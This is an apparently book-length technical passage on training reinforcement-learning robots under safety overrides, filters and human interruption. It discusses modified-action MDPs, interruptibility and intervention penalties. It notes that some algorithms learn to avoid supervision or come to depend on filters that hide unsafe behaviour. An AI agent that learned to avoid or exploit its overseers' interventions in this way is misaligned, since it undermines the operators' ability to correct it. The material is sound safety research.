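*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this to almost any kind of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The paper's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the robot executes action $a$ in state $s$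 when its policy is $\pi$. Without an override, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. If the parcel robot's policy at 0.22 m gives driving on a probability of 70% and braking 30%, the filter changes these to 0% and 100%.

The function may depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the robot start. It covers worn motors and exploration noise too, because both make the executed action differ from the proposed one.

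Langlois and Everitt then worked out what common algorithms learn in such a process. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa credit each result to the executed action, but they differ in how they value the next state.

| Algorithm | Value of the next state | The final policy is suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the value of the best action there | a world without the override |
| Virtual Sarsa | the value of an action drawn from the policy, before any override | a world without the override |
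| Empirical Sarsa | the value of the action the robot really executes there | a world where the override can act later, but not on the current step |
| Direct reward maximisation | none, as it compares whole policies by their total reward | the world with the override |

Q-learning doesn't account for the override because its updates always assume that the robot will take the best action next, even if the override regularly prevents it. Virtual Sarsa doesn't account for it either, because it uses the action the policy would have chosen. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, so it learns to avoid places where the override often acts, much as Sarsa in the cliff walk learned to avoid places where random moves led to falls.

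Virtual Sarsa ignores the override even though it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This disproves the suggestion from earlier experiments that being on-policy determines whether an algorithm ignores the override.

Empirical Sarsa also has a weakness, because its equations may have no solution if the override reacts to the policy. Langlois and Everitt construct such a case, in which the override changes an action only when the policy is certain to choose it. They also prove that the algorithm finds a solution when one exists, provided the robot explores enough.

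### A short path by a ledge

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 3 steps along a ledge or in 6 steps by a detour. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 10, and rewards are not discounted. After the robot's first step on the ledge path, an override activates half the time. It leads the robot away from the ledge and around to the goal, which adds 10 steps.

At the ledge, going forward reaches the goal in 2 more steps and is worth $10 - 2 = 8$. Withdrawing takes 12 steps and is worth $10 - 12 = -2$. Q-learning on executed actions assigns the long route's value to "withdraw", so "forward" keeps its value of 8. Subtracting 1 for the first step gives the short path a value of 7.

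An algorithm that counts interruptions averages the two results:

$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 2$$

| Algorithm and record | Short path | Detour | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed actions | 7 | 4 | short path |
| Virtual Sarsa, executed actions | 7 | 4 | short path |
| Empirical Sarsa, executed actions | 2 | 4 | detour |
| Direct reward maximisation | 2 | 4 | detour |
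| Q-learning, proposed actions | 2 | 4 | detour |
| Q-learning, proposed actions, intervention penalty of 1 | 1.5 | 4 | detour |

When Q-learning records the executed actions, it keeps sending the robot down the short path because it estimates a return of 7 points, although the robot earns only 2 on average. More training does not help, because every interruption is recorded under "withdraw" and does not change the estimate for "forward".

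If the record stores proposed actions instead, the same algorithm learns to take the detour. It averages both results of "forward", 8 and −2, so the action has a value of 3 at the ledge and the ledge path has a value of 2 from the start. The choice of action to record can therefore affect the learned behavior as much as the choice of algorithm.

The right value for the short path depends on whether the override is permanent. If it is, the path is worth 2. If the override is later removed and the ledge was never dangerous, the path is worth 7.

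If the ledge is dangerous, even 7 may be far too high. Suppose the override fires whenever the ledge is wet and never when it is dry. Without the override, the robot would certainly fall from the wet ledge, but its own sensors do not detect the water. The robot executes "forward" only on dry days, so the records contain only successes. If a fall costs 100 points and ends the trip, the path without an override is worth 7 on dry days and −102 on wet ones, an average of about −48 if the two are equally common. Langlois and Everitt's result does not cover this case, because their override depends only on the policy and on states that the algorithm can tell apart.

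An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions can also fail to learn to avoid damage that causes those changes. Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a grid world where passing over a bottle of whisky earned a small reward but made many later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to take the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy, a form of direct reward maximisation, learned to avoid it. Similarly, a parcel robot trained by Q-learning on executed actions might take a shortcut over broken glass, because the algorithm would ignore the effect of a damaged wheel that kept pulling the robot off course.

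Engineers can avoid this by recording the two kinds of change differently. If they store the command the policy sent to the damaged wheel, the damage becomes part of the environment and Q-learning accounts for it. They can still store the executed action after an intervention. This works only if the change depends on the state and the proposed action, not on the rest of the policy.

More generally, algorithms that count interruptions can learn to avoid supervision itself, whereas those that ignore interruptions have no such incentive.

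### Every action in every state

The proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the robot to execute every action, including unsafe ones, in every state infinitely often. Random exploration normally ensures this, but Langlois and Everitt point out that it no longer does once something else can change the robot's action.

In the ledge example, the robot meets the condition because the override lets it go forward half the time. A strict override violates the condition. For example, the parcel robot's filter never lets it drive on from 0.22 m at 1 m/s, however often the policy proposes doing so. The theorem then does not guarantee that Q-learning will find the policy that would be best without the override.

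Orseau and Armstrong saw the difficulty and therefore do not allow interruptions to be certain. The probability $\theta$ has to start below 1 and approach it slowly. In one version of their scheme, on the $n$th visit to a state, the policy makes a random move with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, and an interruption fails to take effect with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there are four actions, the robot executes any particular forbidden one with a probability of at least

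$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

These probabilities add up to about 2.4 over the first 10,000 visits and about 3.6 over the first million, and the total grows without limit. If the forbidden action is driving off the platform, the scheme requires at least two or three falls from that one state in 10,000 visits. The proof also assumes ergodicity, which a fall onto the rails would break. Safe interruptibility is therefore better suited to an operator who sometimes interrupts a harmless task than to a filter that must prevent every fall.

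Under a strict override, the policy Q-learning learns near the edge can depend on its starting values. Suppose the programmer starts every value at 0. A delivery ten seconds away is worth about 37 points, so braking near the edge soon gets a positive value, while the value of driving on is never updated and stays at 0. The policy learns to brake, but only because the starting value was lower than the value learned for braking.

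If the programmer starts every value at 100 to encourage exploration, the values of the actions the robot tries fall towards their true level, while the value of driving on stays at 100. The policy proposes driving on at every visit, but the override replaces it each time, so no record corrects its value. Q-learning also passes this high value back to neighbouring states. One step further from the edge, moving towards it gets a value of about 99. The robot can therefore learn to head for the place where the override always stops it.

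A mask can keep the false value out of the calculation if the Q-learning update uses only the actions allowed in the next state. The robot then learns the best route that the mask permits. Its learned values contain no information about forbidden actions, so the policy still needs the mask.

### When the override blocks the gradient

Robots that choose speeds or joint angles often use an *actor-critic* method, and most don't use a table of values. An actor-critic method trains two neural networks. The critic estimates how good an action is in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training changes its parameters along the *gradient*, the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

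Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, show what an override does to it. If the override $\eta$ turns the policy's proposal $\pi_\theta(s)$ into the executed action $\tilde a$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \eta(s, \pi_\theta(s))\; \nabla_{\tilde a} C(s, \tilde a)\big]$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ is the expected return and $C$ is the critic's estimate. The term with $C$ measures how the estimate changes with the executed action. The term with $\eta$ measures how the executed action changes with the policy.

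If the override switches fully to braking, the robot brakes equally hard whether the policy proposed 0.8 or 0.7 m/s. The term with $\eta$ is then zero, which makes the whole product zero, so even a perfect critic could not improve the policy on that step. Engineers can avoid this by treating the override as part of the environment, but then action aliasing makes it hard for the critic to tell proposed actions apart.

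Cao and colleagues replace the switch with a gradual blend, in a method called AutoSafe:

$$\tilde a = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's proposal, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback's action, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. If $\Delta$ is the remaining safety margin, scaled to run from 1 down to 0, then

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

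The *sharpness* $p$ determines how late the fallback takes effect, and the policy learns it during training, within a range from 1 to 25. If the parcel robot's policy proposes 1 m/s and the fallback commands a standstill, the blend gives these speeds:

| Safety margin | Speed with $p = 1$ (m/s) | Speed with $p = 5$ (m/s) | Speed with $p = 25$ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
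| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, changing the proposed action still changes the executed action, so the policy can learn from the step. The blend also reduces random exploration near the boundary. At a margin of 0.1 with $p = 5$, 40% of the noise in the policy's commands reaches the wheels.

At the boundary, $\lambda$ is 1 and the gradient is blocked again, but AutoSafe gives the policy a chance to learn before it gets there. How much it can learn depends on $p$. Training adjusts $p$ to earn more reward, and this can make the blend nearly as abrupt as a switch.

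### What the smooth blend achieved

Cao and colleagues compared the blend with a hard switch to the same kind of fallback, and with training without an override. They used four simulated tasks and trained each method five times. In one task, a four-legged robot carries a virtual parcel over ground with bumps of up to 4 cm. In another, the policy controls insulin doses. The table gives the average return, with the average number of safety violations in brackets.

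| Task | No override | Hard switch | Smooth blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478.6 (74.4) | 384.5 (0) | 477.7 (0) |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155.0 (24.4) | −124.0 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Flying a drone to a target | 0.6 (2,437.2) | 17.5 (50.0) | 740.8 (0) |
| Four-legged parcel delivery | 601.5 (1,895.6) | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 2,015.2 (0) |

The drone task provides the best evidence for the blend. The drone barely learned the task with a hard switch, but succeeded in every training run with the blend. On the glucose task, the hard switch did slightly better. In parcel delivery, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 758 for the blend and 462 for the switch).

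The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from that of caution, because by default the hard switch acted only at the boundary, whereas the blend began to act before it. An earlier switch might have prevented some of the drone's 50 violations. When Cao and colleagues varied the switching threshold, earlier intervention made the robot more conservative and later intervention led to more violations.

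In a separate cart-pole test, the fallback always steered the cart back to the centre, while the policy had to hold it either at the centre or 0.1 m or 0.2 m away. With a hard switch, the rate of interventions fell at first. For the two off-centre targets, it stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, or less than seven minutes at 50 decisions a second, and the critic's errors rose sharply at the same time. With the blend, the policy relied less and less on the fallback.

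The parcel robot's fallback also conflicts with its task, since braking keeps the robot safe at the edge but doesn't get a parcel to a kiosk there. A policy that keeps triggering the brake may collect plenty of experience without learning how to approach the kiosk safely.

Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart-pole three times. They report that it operated safely and its performance improved, and the weight of the fallback decreased during training. But a pole on a short track is much simpler than a robot in a crowd. They acknowledge that their method needs prior knowledge of how the machine moves, and that moving obstacles may require changes to the fallback or the safe set.

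### Separate records for the policy and the model

Engineers can keep separate records of an overridden step for different purposes. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) store each overridden step twice because their method trains both a policy and a model of the robot's motion. "Dyna" is an older design in which an algorithm learns such a model and then practises in it.

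Suppose the parcel robot's policy proposes moving towards the edge at 0.8 m/s and the override reduces this to 0.5 m/s. The policy's record contains the proposed action and a penalty equal to the size of the correction, while the model's record contains the executed action and the reward without that penalty.

| Record for training | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.8 m/s | −0.31 |
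| The model of motion | 0.5 m/s | −0.01 |

The model learns how the robot responds from the executed action. If it learned from the proposed action instead, it would learn that a command of 0.8 m/s moves the robot at only 0.5 m/s near the edge. It might then predict that driving towards the edge is safe because the wheels always slow down there. The policy, however, needs the proposed action so that the penalty applies to the proposal that caused the correction.

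The override in this method is a neural network that trains only inside the learned model, where simulated falls do no damage. The model is an ensemble of seven networks, and the method treats a prediction as too uncertain to trust when the networks disagree. During training, the override earns 1 point for every step that stays safe and certain, and loses 100 points if the robot fails or the prediction becomes too uncertain.

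The override sensibly treats an untried action as a failure if nobody knows where it leads, whereas an ordinary value table may leave "drive on" with a harmless-looking guess. The robot then practises under this override and collects 40,000 new steps. The researchers retrain the model on the larger dataset and repeat the process, so the area where the robot can move grows as the model improves.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal at 4.1 m without passing the end of its track at 4.8 m or letting the pole lean more than 24 degrees. In the other, a two-legged walker with six motors had to move forward without falling or jumping too high.

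The method had at most one failure in each cart-pole run. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with, including a Lagrangian method. It earned the highest return of the safe methods on the cart-pole task, and about the same return as the Lagrangian method on the walker. A model-based method without a safety mechanism earned a higher return on both tasks.

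The failure counts leave out the initial data collection. The method needs enough experience to train an initial model, and the researchers collected it without safety constraints, replacing every second action with a random one. This took 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for the walker. A parcel robot making ten decisions a second would need about 111 hours to complete 4 million steps. Recorded data from another controller could replace this stage, but only if it covered enough different actions.

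The results also cannot show how much the separate records contributed, because the researchers did not test a version that stored the proposed action for the model or the executed action for the policy. They removed several other parts of the method one at a time, including the way the override describes safe actions and the choice of starting states, and measured the effect.

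## Does training under an override cost performance, and what if the override is removed?

An override that keeps a robot from driving over an edge also keeps it from trying some actions, a few of which might have been useful. Oh and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the common view that hard safety limits disturb learning and lower the reward a robot can eventually reach. Choudhary (*Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, 2025) adds that safety filters often push robots off their intended paths when other agents move around them, which makes the robots' tasks take longer.

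Oh and colleagues prove that the performance loss from training under an override is avoidable in principle. If the override is permissive enough, the best policy trained under it and run with it achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The proof is short and convincing under its assumptions, but it covers only the policy and override together, not the policy alone.

### The filtered decision process

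The proof compares two versions of the robot's problem. In the first there is no override, and the robot may use only actions that are certain to keep it inside the largest safe set. Call these actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. In the second, the *filtered decision process*, the robot may propose any action $a$, and the override $\phi$ turns it into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$. The override becomes part of the robot's world:

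$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward.

Under a perfect override, which changes only unsafe actions, the robot can end up executing exactly the actions in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and for any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state,

$$\max_{a}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big] = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]$$

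On the left, $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The optimal values in each problem must satisfy that problem's equation, which has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1. Both problems therefore have the same optimal value in every safe state.

Suppose the parcel robot can choose any speed up to 0.5 m/s without leaving the largest safe set. Speeds of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 m/s are worth 20, 24 and 27 points, respectively. The table shows what each proposed speed is worth under three overrides, assuming later decisions have the same value in every case.

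| Proposed speed (m/s) | Override reduces it to 0.5 m/s | Override stops the robot | Cautious override allows only 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 | 27 | 20 | 24 |

The first two overrides are perfect in this state, and the best proposal under either is worth 27 points, the same as the best safe action. The robot loses 3 points under the cautious override, and no amount of training can recover them.

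When the override reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, proposals of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 m/s are all optimal. A policy that always proposes 1 m/s therefore satisfies the theorem, but it would leave the safe set as soon as somebody switched the override off. If the override stops the robot instead, proposing 1 m/s loses 7 points, so training favors the safe speed.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem has three parts. Every training run stays inside the safe set, whatever the algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges on the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then the policy and override together achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

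The convergence part of the theorem only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already had, along with its conditions, such as sufficient exploration. An override would have prevented the collisions of Andersson and Doherty's robot, but the theorem gives no reason to think that training would have found a better policy than the mediocre one it settled on.

The proof also assumes that transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, which is nearly true for a mapped platform edge but not for passengers who adapt to the robot's behaviour.

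The most demanding assumption is the perfect override, which engineers can't compute for most practical robots. If the parcel robot has to deliver to a hatch 0.2 m from the edge and its override keeps it at least 0.3 m away, it can't make the delivery. Choudhary describes how this happens with a learned filter when a threshold set higher than necessary makes the estimated safe set smaller than the real one. Such a filter is still safe, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

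### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target inside a walled square without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster along a circle inside the wall. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

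Two overrides used the same learned fallback. One simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came almost to rest without a violation. The other replaced the simulation with a neural network's estimate of how safe the action was.

With the simulated check, the car had no violations in any run. With the learned estimate it had some, but fewer than with CPO or with an ordinary learner whose training episodes ended at each violation. On Goal, both overrides led to about the same final return as ordinary training. CPO also reached that return, but only after much longer training. On Circle, the car with the simulated check earned a clearly higher return than all the others.

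That last result goes beyond the theorem, which proves only that the override won't reduce the best achievable return. An ordinary learner could in principle have found the same fast and safe way of driving, so the override must have made it easier to find. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because Circle rewards driving fast near a wall, where an untrained car wastes many attempts on crashes. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, and the override sped up learning much less. They leave the override's general effect on learning speed to future work.

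The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. Before that, the fallback had trained in simulation for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policy. Oh and colleagues do not count violations from that stage, but there were presumably many, because the network learns about danger from experience. They point out that engineers need to build the override only once for a given robot and set of hazards, and can then train any number of task policies under it.

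Neither override was perfect in the theorem's sense. The learned estimate let some violations through, and the simulated check rejected any action from which this fallback couldn't stop the car in time, even if a better fallback could have. The experiment is good evidence that a reasonable approximation can work on a simulated car, which can always stop safely. It doesn't show how much a more cautious override would reduce return.

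### What the filter changed for a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured learning speed directly and then switched the filter off. Their simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and could earn up to 1 point at each of 250 steps. The path went slightly beyond the permitted space, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking a limit.

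The researchers made three changes to ordinary training. A predictive filter corrected the policy's actions, the policy lost points in proportion to the square of each correction, and every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting positions.

Drones trained with all three changes broke a limit on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67 to 83% for drones trained without the filter. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, to ensure that its calculation always had a solution.

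Ordinary training took 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as training with the filter and safe starts. But each step with all three changes took five times as long to compute, so in simulation the drone would have needed about twice as much computing time as with ordinary training to pass that return. On a real robot, which makes a fixed number of decisions per second, needing fewer steps would matter more.

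Training with the filter improved final performance only slightly. With the filter on during testing, the best version trained with it scored 214.1, while a version trained without it but with a suitable penalty for breaking limits scored 210.3. Both scores varied by about 14 points. Most of the filter's benefit therefore came during training.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone along a flatter figure of eight, using policies trained in simulation. Over five flights, the filter-trained policy with a correction weight of 1 averaged 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty and 311.7 for one trained with a penalty for breaking limits. The researchers set the real drone's filter to allow for a model error of 0.0515, although the largest they had measured was 0.1267, because covering the outliers would have made the filter more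 cautious. Leaving out the outliers may be tolerable for a drone in a laboratory, but at a platform edge one such error could send a robot over.

### Switching the filter off

The next table gives the simulated drone's average return when the researchers tested the same policies with and without the filter.

| How the policy trained | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
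| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with a weight of 1 had the best score with the filter on, but its score fell by 85% when the filter was removed. Its performance with the filter on would not have revealed this. A parcel robot's delivery record could likewise look just as good until someone disconnects the override.

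Removing the filter didn't change the average return at a penalty weight of 10, but it raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50. Every policy in the experiment broke the limits without the filter, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should keep the filter on, even after training with a correction penalty.

The policies trained without the filter scored higher without it, partly by flying outside the permitted space, and lost up to 22 points when the researchers added it. A policy is tuned to its training conditions, including any override, so adding an override after training can also reduce performance.

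In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about removing the override. They trained a simulated car to drift, or slide sideways, along a curve. The policy chose how tightly the car should turn, and a predictive filter adjusted the choice to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path. They show three training episodes. In the early one, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far that the episode ended. The corrections were smaller in the middle episode and smaller still in the late one. They suggest that after enough training, engineers could remove the filter to save computing time.

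They did not test this, and the corrections may have shrunk for two other reasons. The car's reward already penalized straying from the path, so the policy would have learned to stay close to it with or without a filter. The random noise that the algorithm added to the car's actions also faded during training, which by itself would leave the filter less to correct.

The car also followed the path less accurately on unfamiliar tracks. With the filter still running, its typical distance from the path was 0.13 m on the training track and between 0.26 and 0.39 m on three new ones. These errors are well within 1.5 m, but without the filter, nothing would correct a larger error on a new track.

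### Why intervention penalties are hard to set

The drone results suggest that a penalty for corrections reduces a policy's dependence on its override. Yang and colleagues' quadruped also almost stopped triggering its recovery controller under such a penalty. But the method can fail badly. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried a fixed penalty for each intervention on a simulated robot that had to press the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding the shield ahead of its task, and its task performance collapsed.

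A value between the two may work, but a designer would have to find it by trial and error for each task. The drone, by contrast, kept a return above 200 under the filter for correction weights from 0.1 to 100.

Part of the difference may come from the shape of the penalty. Suppose the parcel robot may move at up to 0.5 m/s and loses points equal to the square of any excess. It then loses 0.01 points for proposing 0.6 m/s and 0.25 points for proposing 1 m/s. Because it loses so little for slightly exceeding the limit, it can keep working close to it. Under a fixed penalty, the robot would lose the same number of points for either proposal, and could avoid losing them only by staying clear of the limit. However, the squared penalty does little to train the policy to remove the last small excess, which may be why the drones still broke limits without their filter.

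The tasks also differed. The drone could avoid every correction by flying a slightly smaller figure of eight, but the button-pressing robot shared its space with obstacles that moved on their own. If a passenger steps in front of the parcel robot, the override brakes even if the policy was driving sensibly. Penalizing that intervention has the same effect as a penalty for coming close to people, and in a crowd the robot may again earn the most reward by staying parked. An intervention penalty therefore works much better at the edge than around people, and a designer could apply it only at the edge, where the robot alone is responsible for getting too close.

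### Correcting the action earlier

Thumm and colleagues looked for a way to reduce interventions without a penalty. Thumm and Althoff's earlier shield lets an arm start moving towards a person who may step away, so the arm brakes abruptly mid-action if the person stays. Before an action starts, the new method also checks whether the robot could complete it and then brake without entering any space that a person or obstacle could reach by then. If it couldn't, the method changes the action in one of two ways.

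*Proactive replacement* draws random actions and executes the first one that passes the check. If none passes after a set number of attempts, the robot performs a neutral action, such as not moving.

*Proactive projection* searches for a safe target near the one the policy chose. It takes the space that each obstacle could reach and enlarges it by the radius of the robot's body. It then draws a straight line from the robot's current position to where the action and braking would take it, and finds how far along that line the robot can go before entering the enlarged space. If an arm's hand would end up 0.40 m ahead and the enlarged space begins 0.30 m ahead, the new target is at most 0.30 m ahead. The method then plans a movement to the new target and checks it. If the check fails, the method moves the target closer and tries again, and after too many failures it also falls back on the neutral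 action. If the hand is already inside the enlarged space, the target is the nearest point outside it.

Neither correction has to be completely reliable, because the original shield keeps running underneath.

On four Safety Gym tasks, with ten seeds each, projection greatly reduced interventions and lowered return only slightly. Replacement helped less because its random search often found no acceptable action. In the human-robot test, a simulated six-jointed arm had to reach a target beside a person whose recorded movements started from random positions. The shield intervened on 2.5% of steps without the new methods and on about 0.25% with either of them, which is a drop from ten interventions to about one over a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. When the researchers ran the policies on a real arm, they also saw it move away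 from the person more smoothly.

The 0.25% figure covers only the shield's interventions, not the earlier corrections, which also replace actions the policy proposed. Any action that would trigger the shield fails the new check first, so for a given policy the corrections must be at least as frequent as the interventions they prevent. The arm moves more smoothly and startles the person beside it less, but the policy may still be proposing as many dangerous actions as before.

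### Why constrained learning failed beside a person

Thumm and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian method, which should remove the need to guess a fixed penalty. They gave each intervention a cost of 1 and kept the shield running throughout. In Safety Gym the method worked acceptably, though its return was lower than projection's. The robot also learned to press fewer wrong buttons, an error the shield did not guard against.

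The same method never produced a policy that both performed the task beside the simulated person and triggered few interventions, even after an exhaustive search for better settings. The researchers attribute this to the task's complexity.

The arm's limited observations may be another reason. The policy received the direction to its target and a single number for the person, the distance from the robot's hand to the person's head. That number didn't indicate which side the person was on or where their hands were, so the policy could reduce interventions only by staying away from people in every direction. The corrections, however, used the full calculation of where the person could be. If this explanation is right, the constrained method might do much better with more detailed observations, and its failure here is weak evidence against constrained learning in general.

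### Learning to work with the filter

The most recent evidence is from *Turning Safety into Competence*, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a 5.2 m by 3 m field. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line first, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with that filter switched on, without any penalty when the filter intervened.

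Wu and colleagues wanted policies that an opponent can't easily exploit. A policy's *exploitability* is how much less it gets against its most damaging opponent than a perfect player could guarantee. They extend the theorem about permissive overrides to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This holds because a perfect filter never blocks a safe move, so any improvement available in one game is available in the other. The result covers only opponents who also play safely.

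The filter-trained robot won 76.5% of its games in the symmetric version, where both players have the same task, while the eight comparison methods won between 37 and 56%. Its strongest opponent in the pool beat it by a net 11 percentage points, while the comparison methods lost to their strongest opponents by 54 to 75 points. A purpose-built opponent might beat the filter-trained robot by more, so its true exploitability could be higher.

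Four of the comparison robots had trained without the filter and received it only for the matches. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter reduced the best of these robots' win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while the share of its games without a safety violation stayed at about 69%. The robot trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and played 87.9% of them without a violation. Wu and colleagues explain that its policy had learned to work with the filter and avoid needless overrides.

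That explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often the filter intervened, and they didn't test the policy without it. The example of the three overrides suggests that the explanation should hold when interventions hurt the robot's performance. A running robot that is made to brake or stumble loses time and, in a race, the game, so the policy learns to avoid triggering the intervention. It has no such reason to avoid interventions that don't affect performance. Training without a penalty can therefore teach the policy to avoid the overrides that hinder the robot while leaving it dependent on the ones that don't.

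Even with the filter, about one game in ten included a violation. In ten attacking trials against a human opponent, the real robot scored seven touchdowns and committed a violation in two trials. These rates are acceptable in a game between a fit adult and a small robot, but not on a platform.

### When can an override come off?

The easiest way to test how safe the robot would be without the override is to leave it on and count how often it acts. If the override never changes an action during a trip, the trip would have gone the same way without it. The chance of a failure without the override is therefore at most the chance that a trip with the override includes an intervention or a failure.

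This gives engineers an upper limit on the failure rate at no extra risk. If the parcel robot completes 1,000 trips without an intervention or a failure, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 3 trips in 1,000 without the override. Lowering that limit to one trip in a million would take 3 million clean trips, or about 41 years at 200 trips a day. By comparison, a robot that makes ten decisions a second and triggers its override on 0.25% of them does so every 40 seconds on average.

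A cautious override intervenes when nothing is wrong, so the number of interventions can make a good policy look dependent on the override. Engineers then have to switch the override off, in simulation or beside a low step with foam below, and count the falls. They can't rely on the return, as the drone with a correction weight of 10 shows. They should also start the robot in states the override normally prevents, such as 0.2 m from the edge at 1 m/s, where full braking would still stop it in time. A policy trained under the override has hardly any experience of these states, and without the override a push or a map error could put the robot in one.

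The result holds only for the policy and conditions the engineers tested. They have to freeze the policy, because further training can make a network forget a danger it no longer encounters. They also have to repeat the test on wet tiles, with worn brakes and with a delayed sensor.

No test of this kind can show that a robot is safe to work among passengers without an override, because whether it needs one depends on what the passengers do next. A policy could in principle pass the test for the platform edge, but removing that override would gain very little, since checking the braking distance takes almost no computing time. There is a better reason to remove it if the operator builds a rail along the edge that can stop the robot at full speed, because the rail would then prevent falls. The override for passengers would stay on.

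## What changes when a person does the overriding?

An automatic override can prevent only the dangers that engineers have specified. The distance to a platform edge is easy to specify, but nobody has a good formula for detecting a passenger who is about to faint or a child about to chase a ball. A human operator can recognise these moments without one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that hand-written programs can't cover complex surroundings where accidents take many forms. They therefore let a person decide, during training, which actions are unacceptable.

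In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person followed a small wheeled robot along sidewalks and took over by remote control when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway. A driveway can be as flat and empty as the sidewalk, so a controller that only measured distances would have let the robot roll into it.

### Delay, fatigue and inconsistency

If an operator needs 1 s to notice a danger and press a button, the parcel robot travels another metre at 1 m/s before the command reaches its brakes. The next table adds the operator's delay to the robot's reaction time of 0.1 s and leaves the other allowances unchanged.

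| Who stops the robot | Edge buffer (m) | Buffer for a walking person (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic override | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Operator who needs 0.8 s | 1.10 | 3.17 |
| Operator who needs 1 s | 1.30 | 3.69 |
| Operator who looks away for 1 s, then needs 1 s | 2.30 | 6.29 |

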